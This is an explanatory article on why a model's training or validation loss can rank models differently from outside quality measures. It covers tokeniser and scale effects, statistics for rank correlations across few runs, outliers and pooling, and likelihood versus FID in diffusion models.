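# When a model's training loss disagrees with outside measures of its quality

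## What a training loss measures and what an outside test measures

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The training loss measures how far the model's outputs on the training data are from what the data contain, and each step of training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because training already computes the loss at every step, engineers also use it to decide which of several models is best.

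The second use depends on the model with the lower loss also being better at whatever people want it for. It often is, but when it isn't, only a different kind of test will show the problem, because the training curve looks normal.

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call a measure intrinsic if it assesses a model apart from any application, and extrinsic if it assesses how much the model improves an application that contains it. In their example of an extrinsic test, a speech recogniser is run once with each of two language models to see which gives the more accurate transcript. They say that only an extrinsic test can show whether an improvement helps with the task, and that people use intrinsic measures because running whole systems is expensive. The term "outside measure" is a little broader. It covers any test of quality that is neither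 the training objective nor produced by the model being tested, including accuracy on exam-style benchmarks and human ratings.

### Runs, checkpoints and one example of a loss

A run is one complete training of a model with a given configuration and random seed. The configuration is everything the engineer chooses, such as the model's size, its data and its learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The seed is a number that fixes the rest, which in language models means the initial weights and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) reports fifty runs in which both vary, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in a run.

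Losses differ from one kind of model to another, and next-token cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, can stand for all of them here. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over the N tokens of the text:

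L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the summed loss. A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. An average loss of 2.30 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the right tokens was about 0.1.

Validation loss is the same formula applied to text that the engineers kept out of training. Jurafsky and Martin recommend keeping two such sets. Engineers use the development set, also called a validation set, repeatedly while they build the model. They use the test set only once, at the end, because checking it many times and keeping the changes that improved the result would tune the model to that test.

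### Why this is not overfitting

Overfitting is one way a low training loss can mislead, and most introductions to the subject warn about it. The textbook chapter *Generalization* defines it as fitting the training data more closely than the distribution the data came from. A model that has memorised its training text has a very low loss on that text and a higher loss on new text. Both values come from the same loss function, computed on different data, and the well-known remedy is to choose the model by its validation loss.

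A model's loss can disagree with outside measures of its quality even when the loss is computed on held-out data. *Symphonym* (2026) describes a system that matches place names across different scripts. Its developers trained four candidates under different recipes and fixed the rule for choosing among them before any had finished training. The candidate with the best validation loss in all three phases of training was the worst of the four on every downstream measure, and holding out more data would not have revealed this.

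A held-out loss can rank models incorrectly because it depends on things that the outside measure ignores. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that for multiple-choice questions, the loss on the text of the correct answer splits exactly into three parts: the loss from responding with one of the listed options at all, the loss from picking the right option among them, and the loss from the particular wording if an option can be worded in several ways. Accuracy depends only on the second part. For an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over about 39,000 tokens, the loss on correct answers in MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge, averages about 135 bits, of which 95.5 come from producing one of the options at all. So a model could lower its loss a good deal by learning what answers look like, without getting any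 more of them right.

### Two other signals from inside training

Developers also use internal signals other than the loss in place of an outside test. When no formula captures what they want, such as a helpful reply, they ask people or another AI model which of two outputs is better, and train a reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This score is called a learned reward.

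The other signal is the model's assessment of its own work. An agent may report that it has finished a task, or a model may assign a high probability to its own answer, and a developer may take either as evidence of success.

Training signals differ in where their standard comes from. Cross-entropy compares the model's predictions with the actual next word in real text. A learned reward is an estimate fitted to a limited number of judgements, so an output can score well because the estimate is wrong, and training will favour that output as much as a good one. When a model grades its own output, the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both the output and the grade.

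### What the comparison is between

"Does the loss agree with the outside measure?" has different answers depending on what is being compared.

Loss and quality both tend to improve during training, so they usually agree across the checkpoints of a single run. That agreement is only weak evidence that the loss can be used to choose between two finished models. *VISReg* (2026), which presents a method for training image encoders without labels, reports an almost perfect match between the loss and accuracy curves of a single run over 100 epochs (passes through the data). But the two measures can diverge late in a run. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a study of encoders for EEG recordings (electrical signals from the brain), one encoder's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between epochs 29 and 49, while its score after fine-tuning on downstream tasks dropped from 59.05% to 57.07%.

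The two-point drop in the EEG result is small. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on one science benchmark ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model, though only the training step changed. The EEG result is more convincing because a second encoder dropped by about as much and declined on 16 of 23 tasks.

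A signal that works for comparing models may fail to track changes in a single model during training. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) notes that researchers had validated most label-free signals of encoder quality by comparing models, and examines whether those signals also show when a single run loses something it had learned.

Training the same configuration with different seeds shows how much results vary by chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives the standard deviation of the final loss across five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model as 0.0082, so a gap of 0.01 between two such runs is about what chance would produce. Benchmark scores can vary far more. Over eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings in benchmark accuracy, even with the data order fixed, while perplexity (the exponential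 of the cross-entropy) changed relatively little. The error bars that papers usually print do not include these swings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark at ±3.4 points and finds the variation between training runs roughly twice as large. When the loss and a benchmark score rank two seeds differently, the difference in score may be due to chance.

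Engineers mostly want the loss for comparing configurations. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of Baseten, a model-deployment company, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four customers' tasks at many learning rates and batch sizes. They used GPT-5.5 to grade the outputs. With the model, task and fine-tuning method held fixed, lower held-out loss went with better grades. Some agreement was to be expected, because each training example had been revised until it passed the same evaluation later used for grading.

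Training loss agrees less closely with outside tests as the configurations being compared grow more different. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide, shallow language model with a deep, narrow one, both with three billion parameters. The wide model had the lower training loss, but the deep one did consistently better on the harder reasoning benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The disagreement is weak over all the benchmarks together, where the two models' averages were only about a tenth of a point apart. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that the pretraining loss of chemical language models fell as model size, data or compute grew, while results on later tasks varied widely.

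Loss is least reliable for comparing models from different families. O'Neill and colleagues also tested nine Qwen and Llama base models, before any fine-tuning. On some tasks, the Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size but earned lower grades. Part of the difference in loss may be an artefact of how the two families split text into tokens, which means their per-token losses aren't directly comparable.

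### Losses that cannot be compared at all

Two losses are comparable only if they measure the same quantity on the same scale. Losses on different data don't meet this condition, because some text is easier to predict than other text whatever the model. Across the four customer datasets of O'Neill and colleagues, the number of tokens per example that counted towards the loss differed by a factor of about 20. This difference explained around 60% of the variance in final loss, while how well the model had predicted the data before fine-tuning explained 1 or 2%. O'Neill and colleagues compare improvement over the starting model instead of final loss.

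The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, matters just as much. Schaeffer and Koyejo make the point with models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The loss per token of such a model is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 5.5 for 256 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. Choosing by loss would mean choosing the smallest vocabulary. The usual correction is to count per byte of text, because the number of bytes belongs to the text and not to the tokeniser. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

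bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × L / ln 2

At four bytes per token, a loss of 2.30 is 0.83 bits per byte. This conversion only partly solves the problem of comparing models with different tokenisers. On English web text, untrained models with a vocabulary of about 24,000 still score better than those with other vocabulary sizes. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte, before any training, between two published tokenisers with vocabularies of the same size. These figures don't show how much of the difference remains after training. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that comparisons across languages are distorted further because writing systems need different numbers of bytes. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes where an English one takes one, and a larger byte count makes the loss per byte look smaller.

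Many losses are sums of several terms, with weights that the researcher chooses. One experiment in *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) adds a penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to an image encoder's prediction loss to stop the encoder from giving every image the same output. Doubling λ changes the total loss even when the encoder is the same. Two runs with different values of λ therefore minimise different quantities, and only their separate terms can be compared.

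Scale is the simplest of these problems. The squared error of an image model is 65,025 times larger if pixel values run from 0 to 255 than if they run from 0 to 1. Batch size can have a similar effect. When the loss measures how well a model finds the right match among everything else in the batch, a larger batch makes the task harder. *Symphonym* attributes its reversal to a problem of this kind, and says that its loss can rank candidates only within a fixed batch size and objective. Ranking by its four losses would have been a mistake because they were not on the same scale.

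### Counting agreement: Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ

Once the losses are comparable, the question becomes how far two orderings agree. Two statistics are in common use, and Heineman and colleagues set out both. For Spearman's ρ, rank the n runs on each measure and let d be the difference between a run's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact opposite. Kendall's τ works on pairs of runs. If C pairs stand in the same order on both measures and D pairs stand in opposite orders,

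τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

which equals twice the share of pairs ordered alike, minus one. A pair of the second kind is a ranking reversal. Because ρ squares the rank differences, a single run that moves a long way affects it more.

This invented example ranks five runs separately by loss and by accuracy. The lowest loss and the highest accuracy each get rank 1.

| Run | Loss | Test accuracy (%) | Rank by loss | Rank by accuracy | d² |
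|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 61 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2.15 | 64 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2.20 | 63 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2.25 | 66 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 2.30 | 68 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. Five runs make ten pairs. Only B and C are in the same order on both measures, and the other nine pairs are reversed, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Anyone who chose by loss would have picked run A, which did worst on the test. A pattern across only five runs may not prove much, however.

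In the example, a negative correlation means disagreement because rank 1 is the best on both measures. Many papers instead correlate the raw loss with the score. Since a good loss is low and a good score is high, a negative correlation then means agreement. The fine-tuning runs of O'Neill and colleagues gave values of ρ from −0.38 to −0.88, and the single run in *VISReg* gave −0.996 (a Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves and not their ranks). In both cases, lower loss tended to go with better scores. The five invented runs would give +0.9 by the same method.

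## How to read a rank correlation across a few runs

In the five-run example, the order by loss was almost the reverse of the order by test accuracy (ρ = −0.9). How strongly this suggests that the loss is misleading depends on how often five runs would give such a result if loss and accuracy were unrelated.

### Counting the possible orders

If loss and accuracy are unrelated, then with the five runs listed in order of loss, all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders of their accuracies are equally likely. The exact reverse of the loss order gives ρ = −1, and swapping any one of its four pairs of neighbours gives ρ = −0.9. So 5 of the 120 orders give −0.9 or lower, a probability of 0.042. Kendall's τ gives the same probability, because the same five orders are the only ones with a τ of −0.8 or lower.

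This 0.042 is a one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the direction of disagreement. It is the right figure for a researcher who predicted a reversal before seeing the data. A researcher who would have found a ρ of +0.9 just as notable has to count results in both directions. That makes 10 orders out of 120 and a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so the example isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

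With four runs, no rank correlation can be statistically significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test. Four runs can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect reversal has a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.083.

| Runs | Possible orders | Two-sided p-value of a perfect match or reversal | Smallest size of ρ with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | none |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | none |
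| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | below 0.000001 | 0.65 |

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that loss and accuracy are unrelated. It only means that the runs are too few to tell.

### How wide the interval is

A confidence interval makes the uncertainty easier to see. The standard method, the Fisher transformation, converts ρ to z = artanh(ρ), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts both ends back. For Spearman's ρ, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give a standard error that they take from Bonett and Wright:

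SE = √(1 + ρ²/2) / √(n − 3)

For ρ = −0.9 and n = 5, z is −1.47 and its standard error is 0.84. The 95% interval for ρ runs from about −1.0 to +0.17, so these five runs are compatible with anything from an almost perfect reversal to a slight tendency to agree.

Both ends of the confidence interval are approximate. The formula assumes that the data are normally distributed and treats z as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation with so few runs. With five runs and no ties, ρ can take only 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The standard error also depends on the observed ρ, which is very uncertain.

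By the same approximation, a study needs about 30 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ρ of 0.5.

Deutsch and colleagues studied how well automatic scores for summaries match human ratings. One of the scores was ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. With 16 summarisation systems, the 95% interval for Kendall's τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems in the wrong order. On another dataset, with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

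They calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recomputing the correlation each time. The results depended heavily on whether they resampled the documents, the systems or both. To test each method, they split the data in half and checked how often the interval from one half contained the correlation in the other. They hoped for 95%, but a correct 95% interval should do so only about 83% of the time, because the correlation in the second half is also noisy. Resampling both documents and systems gave 82% to 98% across three datasets, and the Fisher method gave 72% to 87%. Resampling only the documents gave 58% to 70%, so those intervals were much too narrow.

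If researchers redraw only the test questions, they don't measure how much the rank correlation would change with different training runs. A claim about how well the loss tracks quality in general has to allow for that variation. Bootstrapping the runs helps little when there are only five, because a sample of five drawn with replacement contains on average only 3.4 different runs.

### What a strong correlation leaves open

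With enough runs the interval is narrow, but even a strong correlation leaves some pairs of runs in the wrong order. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-Off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained 63 small models that both answer questions about simple pictures and generate them. The runs covered seven ways of combining the two tasks during training, three mixes of data and three seeds. Across the runs, the correlation between final loss on a fixed set of examples and average accuracy on the two tasks was −0.926, with a 95% interval of −0.959 to −0.883. They used the raw loss, so the negative sign means agreement.

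The 63 runs make 1,953 pairs. In 90 of those (4.6%), the run with the lower loss was worse on at least one task and no better on the other. This strict count excludes pairs in which the lower-loss run did better on one task but worse on average. For normally distributed data, a ρ of this size means about 12% of pairs are in opposite orders.

Loss was far less useful early on. A quarter of the way through training, its correlation with the final result was only −0.424 (interval −0.623 to −0.173). By the same conversion, about 35% of pairs would be in the wrong order. An engineer who stopped the less promising of two runs at that point to save compute would often stop the wrong one. The models had at most 6.7 million parameters and learned from an artificial world of coloured rectangles, so the percentages may differ for large models.

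### Trying many metrics

A p-value of 0.083 applies to one comparison that the researcher chose in advance. If a researcher compares the loss of five runs with 20 metrics that are unrelated to it and independent of one another, the chance that at least one reaches a ρ of 0.9 in either direction is 1 − (110/120)²⁰, or about 82%. Real benchmarks are correlated with one another, so the true chance is lower, but trying several checkpoints or several versions of the loss raises it.

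The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 metrics, that lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025. The smallest two-sided p-value that five runs can give is 0.017, so even a perfect reversal would not be significant after the correction. Meeting the corrected threshold would take at least seven runs.

### Noise

Variation between seeds usually weakens the correlation between loss and test score. How much depends on their reliability, the share of the differences between configurations that would reappear with new seeds. Charles Spearman published the standard formula in 1904:

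observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of loss × reliability of score)

If the true correlation between the loss and a benchmark is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.54. So a weak observed correlation may be due to a noisy benchmark. Training each configuration with four seeds and averaging the results would raise the reliabilities to 0.97 and 0.80, and the observed correlation to 0.71.

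Human ratings are noisy as well. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimate that a metric that always picked the better of two translation systems would still disagree with the human ratings on 4.7% of pairs, because people judged only a limited number of translations. But most of the disagreement they found isn't due to noise. BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, disagreed with the ratings on 14.1% of pairs, and they estimate that it would still be wrong on 12.7% without any noise.

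Correcting a correlation by inverting Spearman's formula, which means dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the estimated reliabilities, can give impossible values when the reliabilities are estimated from only a few runs. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how difficult each training image is for a classifier, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each. They estimated the reliabilities from only two seeds, and some came out near zero. The corrected correlation was larger than 1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

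Li and Ni instead correct the correlation only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then divide by their upper confidence limits to keep the correction from becoming extremely large. Applied to all 50,000 images, their method raised a correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. With small samples, it usually makes no correction. In their simulations with 20 items and low reliability, at least one reliability failed the test 94% of the time. Five runs give even less information, so it is better to report the uncorrected correlation and say that noise has probably weakened it.

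Noise can also make a correlation too strong. If a lucky seed gives a run both a lower loss and a higher score, the two measures appear to agree more than they really do. In Li and Ni's data, the errors of the two difficulty measures correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same seed. In their simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. They avoid this by taking the two measures from different seeds, and researchers with several seeds per configuration could do the same with loss and test score.

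Reliability figures also depend on what the researchers repeated. Jiang and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.98 and 1.00 for their two accuracies, but they calculated these by redrawing the test questions for models that were already trained, so the figures leave out any variation between seeds.

Measuring the variation between seeds takes a lot of compute, but you can find out which benchmarks are noisy from the last checkpoints of a single run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these models also tended to vary most over the last checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

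Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two larger models would do better on a benchmark. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean score over 30 tasks. Averaging removes only the noise between checkpoints, so a run that did well because of a lucky seed still looks good.

### Comparing only similar runs

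Engineers rarely need the loss to tell a good model from a terrible one. They mostly compare runs that are already close, and the correlation is weaker there. Suppose that loss and score have a correlation of 0.9 over a wide range of runs, and that a researcher then looks only at a group whose losses have 30% of the original standard deviation. If the scatter of the scores around the trend stays the same, the correlation in that group is

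0.9 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.9² + 0.9² × 0.3²) = 0.53

When models are similar, their losses differ less but the scatter is the same, so the correlation is weaker even though the link between loss and quality is the same. A correlation measured across very different models therefore overstates how well loss predicts which of two similar models is better.

Heineman and colleagues divide the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a benchmark by the standard deviation of a model's score over its last checkpoints. This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as large ones, while neither number alone predicted this well. For 25 one-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, the gap was only 1.2 standard deviations. Small models agreed with large ones on 46% of pairs on that benchmark, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

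A similar problem arose in machine translation, where the organisers of an annual competition noticed that automatic metrics matched human ratings well across all the systems entered, but often poorly among the best few. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether metrics are less accurate for good systems. They sorted the systems by human rating and computed the correlation in a moving window of four. For German to English, BLEU had a correlation of −1 with the human ratings for the systems ranked first to fourth and of 1 for those ranked second to fifth, even though the two windows share three systems. The correlations were similarly unstable at other levels of quality, so Mathur and colleagues attributed the poor results to small samples and to systems too close together to rank.

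### One unusual run

An outlier can create a correlation even when the other runs have none. In this invented example, the first four runs have no correlation between loss and accuracy, and the fifth has partly failed.

| Run | Loss | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| F | 2.10 | 65 |
| G | 2.12 | 63 |
| H | 2.14 | 66 |
| I | 2.16 | 64 |
| J | 2.60 | 50 |

Over all five runs, the Pearson correlation between raw loss and accuracy is a near-perfect −0.98, but this shows only that the loss can identify a failed run. Spearman's ρ is less sensitive to run J because it depends only on the run's last place on both measures, not on how far behind it was. Even so, including run J moves ρ from 0 to −0.5.

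Mathur and colleagues found real cases of outliers distorting Pearson correlations. YiSi-2, a metric that scores a translation by comparing it with the original text, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over 22 English-to-German systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. An outlier can also hide agreement. For Gujarati to English, YiSi-2's correlation was −0.57 with all 11 systems and 0.82 without one of them. A later section describes an example from world models, where removing the data from one step changes a correlation from −0.88 to −0.01.

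Dropping outliers is risky if the researcher picks them after seeing the result. Mathur and colleagues used a fixed rule that drops any system whose human rating is more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median. The rule doesn't use the metric's scores, since a system with an odd score may be one the metric got wrong.

Using ranks doesn't help much when a whole group of runs has failed. In the experiment of Jiang and colleagues, 16 of the 63 runs never mastered the generation task. They tested the ratio between the sizes of the two tasks' gradients (the adjustments that each task calls for) as one predictor of the final result. Its rank correlation with that result was −0.65 over all measured checkpoints, but 0.02 among those from runs that had mastered generation, so it could only detect failure. The loss still correlated strongly with the final result among the 47 successful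 runs, at −0.92.

### Checkpoints of one run

The permutation test assumes that every order is equally likely when loss and accuracy are unrelated. That isn't true of checkpoints from a single run, because both tend to improve as training goes on. In many runs the learning rate also falls for most of training, so it will correlate with accuracy about as strongly as the loss does.

Checkpoints from the same run also share a seed and a configuration, so each one adds little new information. Suppose five runs have ten checkpoints each, and any two checkpoints of a run have a correlation of 0.9 in both loss and score. If the two measures are otherwise unrelated, the 50 points are equivalent to about 6 independent observations, from 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.9²). The same problem applies to a language-model study described later, whose 15 observations come from five checkpoints and three seeds.

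Careful work can still make the mistake of treating checkpoints from the same run as independent. Jiang and colleagues calculate that 63 runs are enough to detect correlations of 0.362 or more with 80% power, and say that their 252 checkpoints, four from each run, lower that limit to 0.178. But 0.178 is the limit for 252 independent observations, so the real one is higher. Even the 63 runs aren't fully independent, because they are 21 settings with three seeds each.

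Jiang and colleagues allow for this in the correlations themselves. They calculate the intervals by resampling whole runs, with all their checkpoints, and also give correlations with the effect of the training step removed. The simplest solution is to use one point per run.

### Pooling different groups

Combining several groups of runs can produce a correlation with the opposite sign to the correlation within each group. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained models to predict a shopper's next action from their previous ones. In one experiment, the models had to tell the correct next item from a set of wrong ones. Brüel Gabrielsson varied the number of extra wrong items from none to about two million at each of five compute budgets, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The outside measure was recall@10, the share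 of cases in which the correct item was among the model's top ten choices from a catalogue of 13.6 million.

One of the losses measures how well the model picks the correct item from those in its own training batch. Over all 44 combinations of budget and number of wrong items, its correlation with recall was −0.65, so lower loss seemed to go with better recommendations. Within each of the two largest budgets, the correlation was between +0.97 and +1.00, so lower loss went with worse recommendations. At those budgets, extra wrong items made this loss worse and recall better. The pooled correlation is negative mostly because a larger budget improves both loss and recall. An engineer who trusted it would have used no extra wrong items, which was the worst choice at both of the largest budgets.

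Brüel Gabrielsson also computed a validation loss against the full catalogue and correlated it with recall@10 and with NDCG@10, which scores a ranking higher the closer the correct item is to the top. A negative correlation again means that the loss and the metric agree.

| Compute budget (operations) | Models | Loss and recall@10 | Loss and NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 8 | +0.93 | +0.29 |
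| 10¹⁶ | 9 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| 10¹⁷ | 9 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| 10¹⁸ | 9 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| 10¹⁹ | 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On recall@10, the correlation goes from strong disagreement to perfect agreement as the budget grows. The agreement at the two largest budgets is well supported because it appears on every ranking metric. The disagreement at the smallest budget is less certain. An exact test of the +0.93 correlation across eight models gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.002, but the other ranking metrics gave only +0.24 to +0.29 for the same models. For the budgets in between, nine models are too few to draw strong conclusions. The approximate 95% interval for a correlation of +0.10 runs from −0.61 to +0.72.

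The correlation also depends on what differs between the models. When Brüel Gabrielsson varied their size and architecture instead, loss and recall@10 agreed closely, with correlations between −0.97 and −0.99 at every budget where the paper reports one. In that experiment the models chose from a much smaller set of items, similar to the one they had trained on.

A few failed runs can have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a model correctly answered questions about pictures it had generated. This accuracy had a correlation of −0.12 with the final result across all checkpoints, but +0.85 among the runs that had mastered generation. Some of the failed models scored high because they generated blank pictures and answered questions about them correctly.

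Li and Ni found the same problem when comparing finished models under different prompts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt, but lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Among 270 comparisons of model pairs on four benchmarks, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. The 16 reversals aren't independent, because most involve Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC, that model's drop with two examples disappeared when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns of a chat.

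### What to report with a correlation

A paper that reports a correlation between loss and quality should give the number of independent runs, separately for each group if the runs differ in budget or model family. It should also give the number of seeds per configuration and say whether each point is a single run or an average. A plot of every run's loss against its score, with the groups marked, will show outliers and clusters that a single coefficient does not show. The paper should say whether the researchers resampled test questions or whole runs to calculate the confidence interval. It should also list every metric they tried, including those that showed no correlation.

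Two sentences would be enough to report the first invented example: "Rank by loss and rank by accuracy had a ρ of −0.9 over five independent runs with one seed each (exact two-sided p = 0.083, approximate 95% interval −1.0 to +0.17). We tried one metric."

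## Likelihood and sample quality in image generators

An image generator produces new images that resemble its training data. Many generators also define a probability distribution over images, so researchers can compute, or at least bound, the probability that the model gives to any image. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability, averaged over a set of images usually held out from training. Its negative is a loss that serves the same purpose as a language model's cross-entropy, with pixel values in place of tokens.

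Researchers usually divide this loss by the number of values in an image and report the result in bits per dimension. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possibilities has a loss of 8 bits per dimension, and good models reach about 3.

Log-likelihood became the standard score for good reasons. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, explain that the loss is the average number of bits needed to compress an image losslessly with a scheme built on the model. The loss also penalises omissions, because a model that gives almost no probability to one kind of test image gets a very bad average. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still calls log-likelihood the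 de facto standard. But Theis and colleagues show that a model can have an excellent log-likelihood and produce almost nothing but noise.

### The mixture argument

Let p be a model with a very good log-likelihood, and let q be a model that produces only random noise. Combine them into a mixture:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

To generate an image, the mixture uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%, so 99 out of 100 samples are noise. But q(x) can't be negative, so the mixture gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that p gives it:

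log m(x) ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The log-likelihood therefore falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm), however large the image is. But the log-likelihood grows in magnitude with the number of pixels. At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image has a log-likelihood of about −6,400 nats, and two models can differ by thousands of nats. Divided among the image's 3,072 values, 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension, which is lost when papers round to two decimal places. Theis and colleagues credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre.

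Although the mixture is bad at generating images from scratch, it would still be useful for other purposes, such as filling in a missing patch of a real photograph. The visible part of the photograph is so much more likely under p than under q that the mixture fills the gap almost exactly as p would.

A model can also produce perfect-looking samples but assign very low likelihood to new images. An example is a lookup table of training images with a little invisible noise added to each. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a new photograph differs from the nearest stored one by 30 levels per value (root mean square). The loss is then about 650 bits per dimension, compared with 8 bits for guessing uniformly among 256 brightness levels.

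Mixing 1% of p with 99% of the lookup table gives a model that does well on both likelihood and sample quality, though it has learned nothing that p hadn't. So neither score limits the other. The argument doesn't show how often the two disagree in practice, since nobody trains mixtures like these. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which models with better likelihood produced samples that fooled people more often, but it used small image patches, and all its models were trained to maximise likelihood.

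### Two losses for diffusion models

Diffusion models provide better evidence, because researchers have trained the same network with a likelihood loss and with other losses. During training, the researchers add random noise to images at many levels, from barely visible to overwhelming, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

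The likelihood loss is the variational bound, an upper limit on the negative log-likelihood that sums one term per noise level. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) also tests a simplified loss, the mean squared error of the predicted noise, averaged equally over all noise levels.

The usual measure of sample quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers pass real and generated images through Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and compare the features it computes. With M for the mean of the features, C for their covariance, and the subscripts t and g for true and generated images, *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) gives the formula as

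FID = ‖M_t − M_g‖² + Tr(C_t + C_g − 2(C_t C_g)^½)

Lower values are better. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) repeated the comparison and added a hybrid loss, which is the simplified loss plus a thousandth of the bound.

| Experiment | Training loss | Negative log-likelihood (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Bound | 3.70 | 13.51 |
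| | Simplified | 3.75 | 3.17 |
| Nichol and Dhariwal, CIFAR-10 | Bound | 2.94 | 11.47 |
| | Hybrid | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| | Simplified | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| Nichol and Dhariwal, ImageNet 64 × 64, 200,000 steps | Bound | 3.57 | 56.7 |
| | Hybrid | 3.62 | 28.0 |
| | Simplified | 3.68 | 27.0 |
| Nichol and Dhariwal, ImageNet 64 × 64, 1.5 million steps | Bound | 3.53 | 40.1 |
| | Hybrid | 3.57 | 19.2 |

In every group, the model trained on the bound has the best likelihood and the worst FID. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, found the same with two network architectures, two ways of adding noise and two datasets. Their likelihood training improved likelihood and worsened FID in all eight comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, one model went from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per dimension while its FID rose from 3.98 to 6.03. The tables don't show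 how much FID varies between seeds, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

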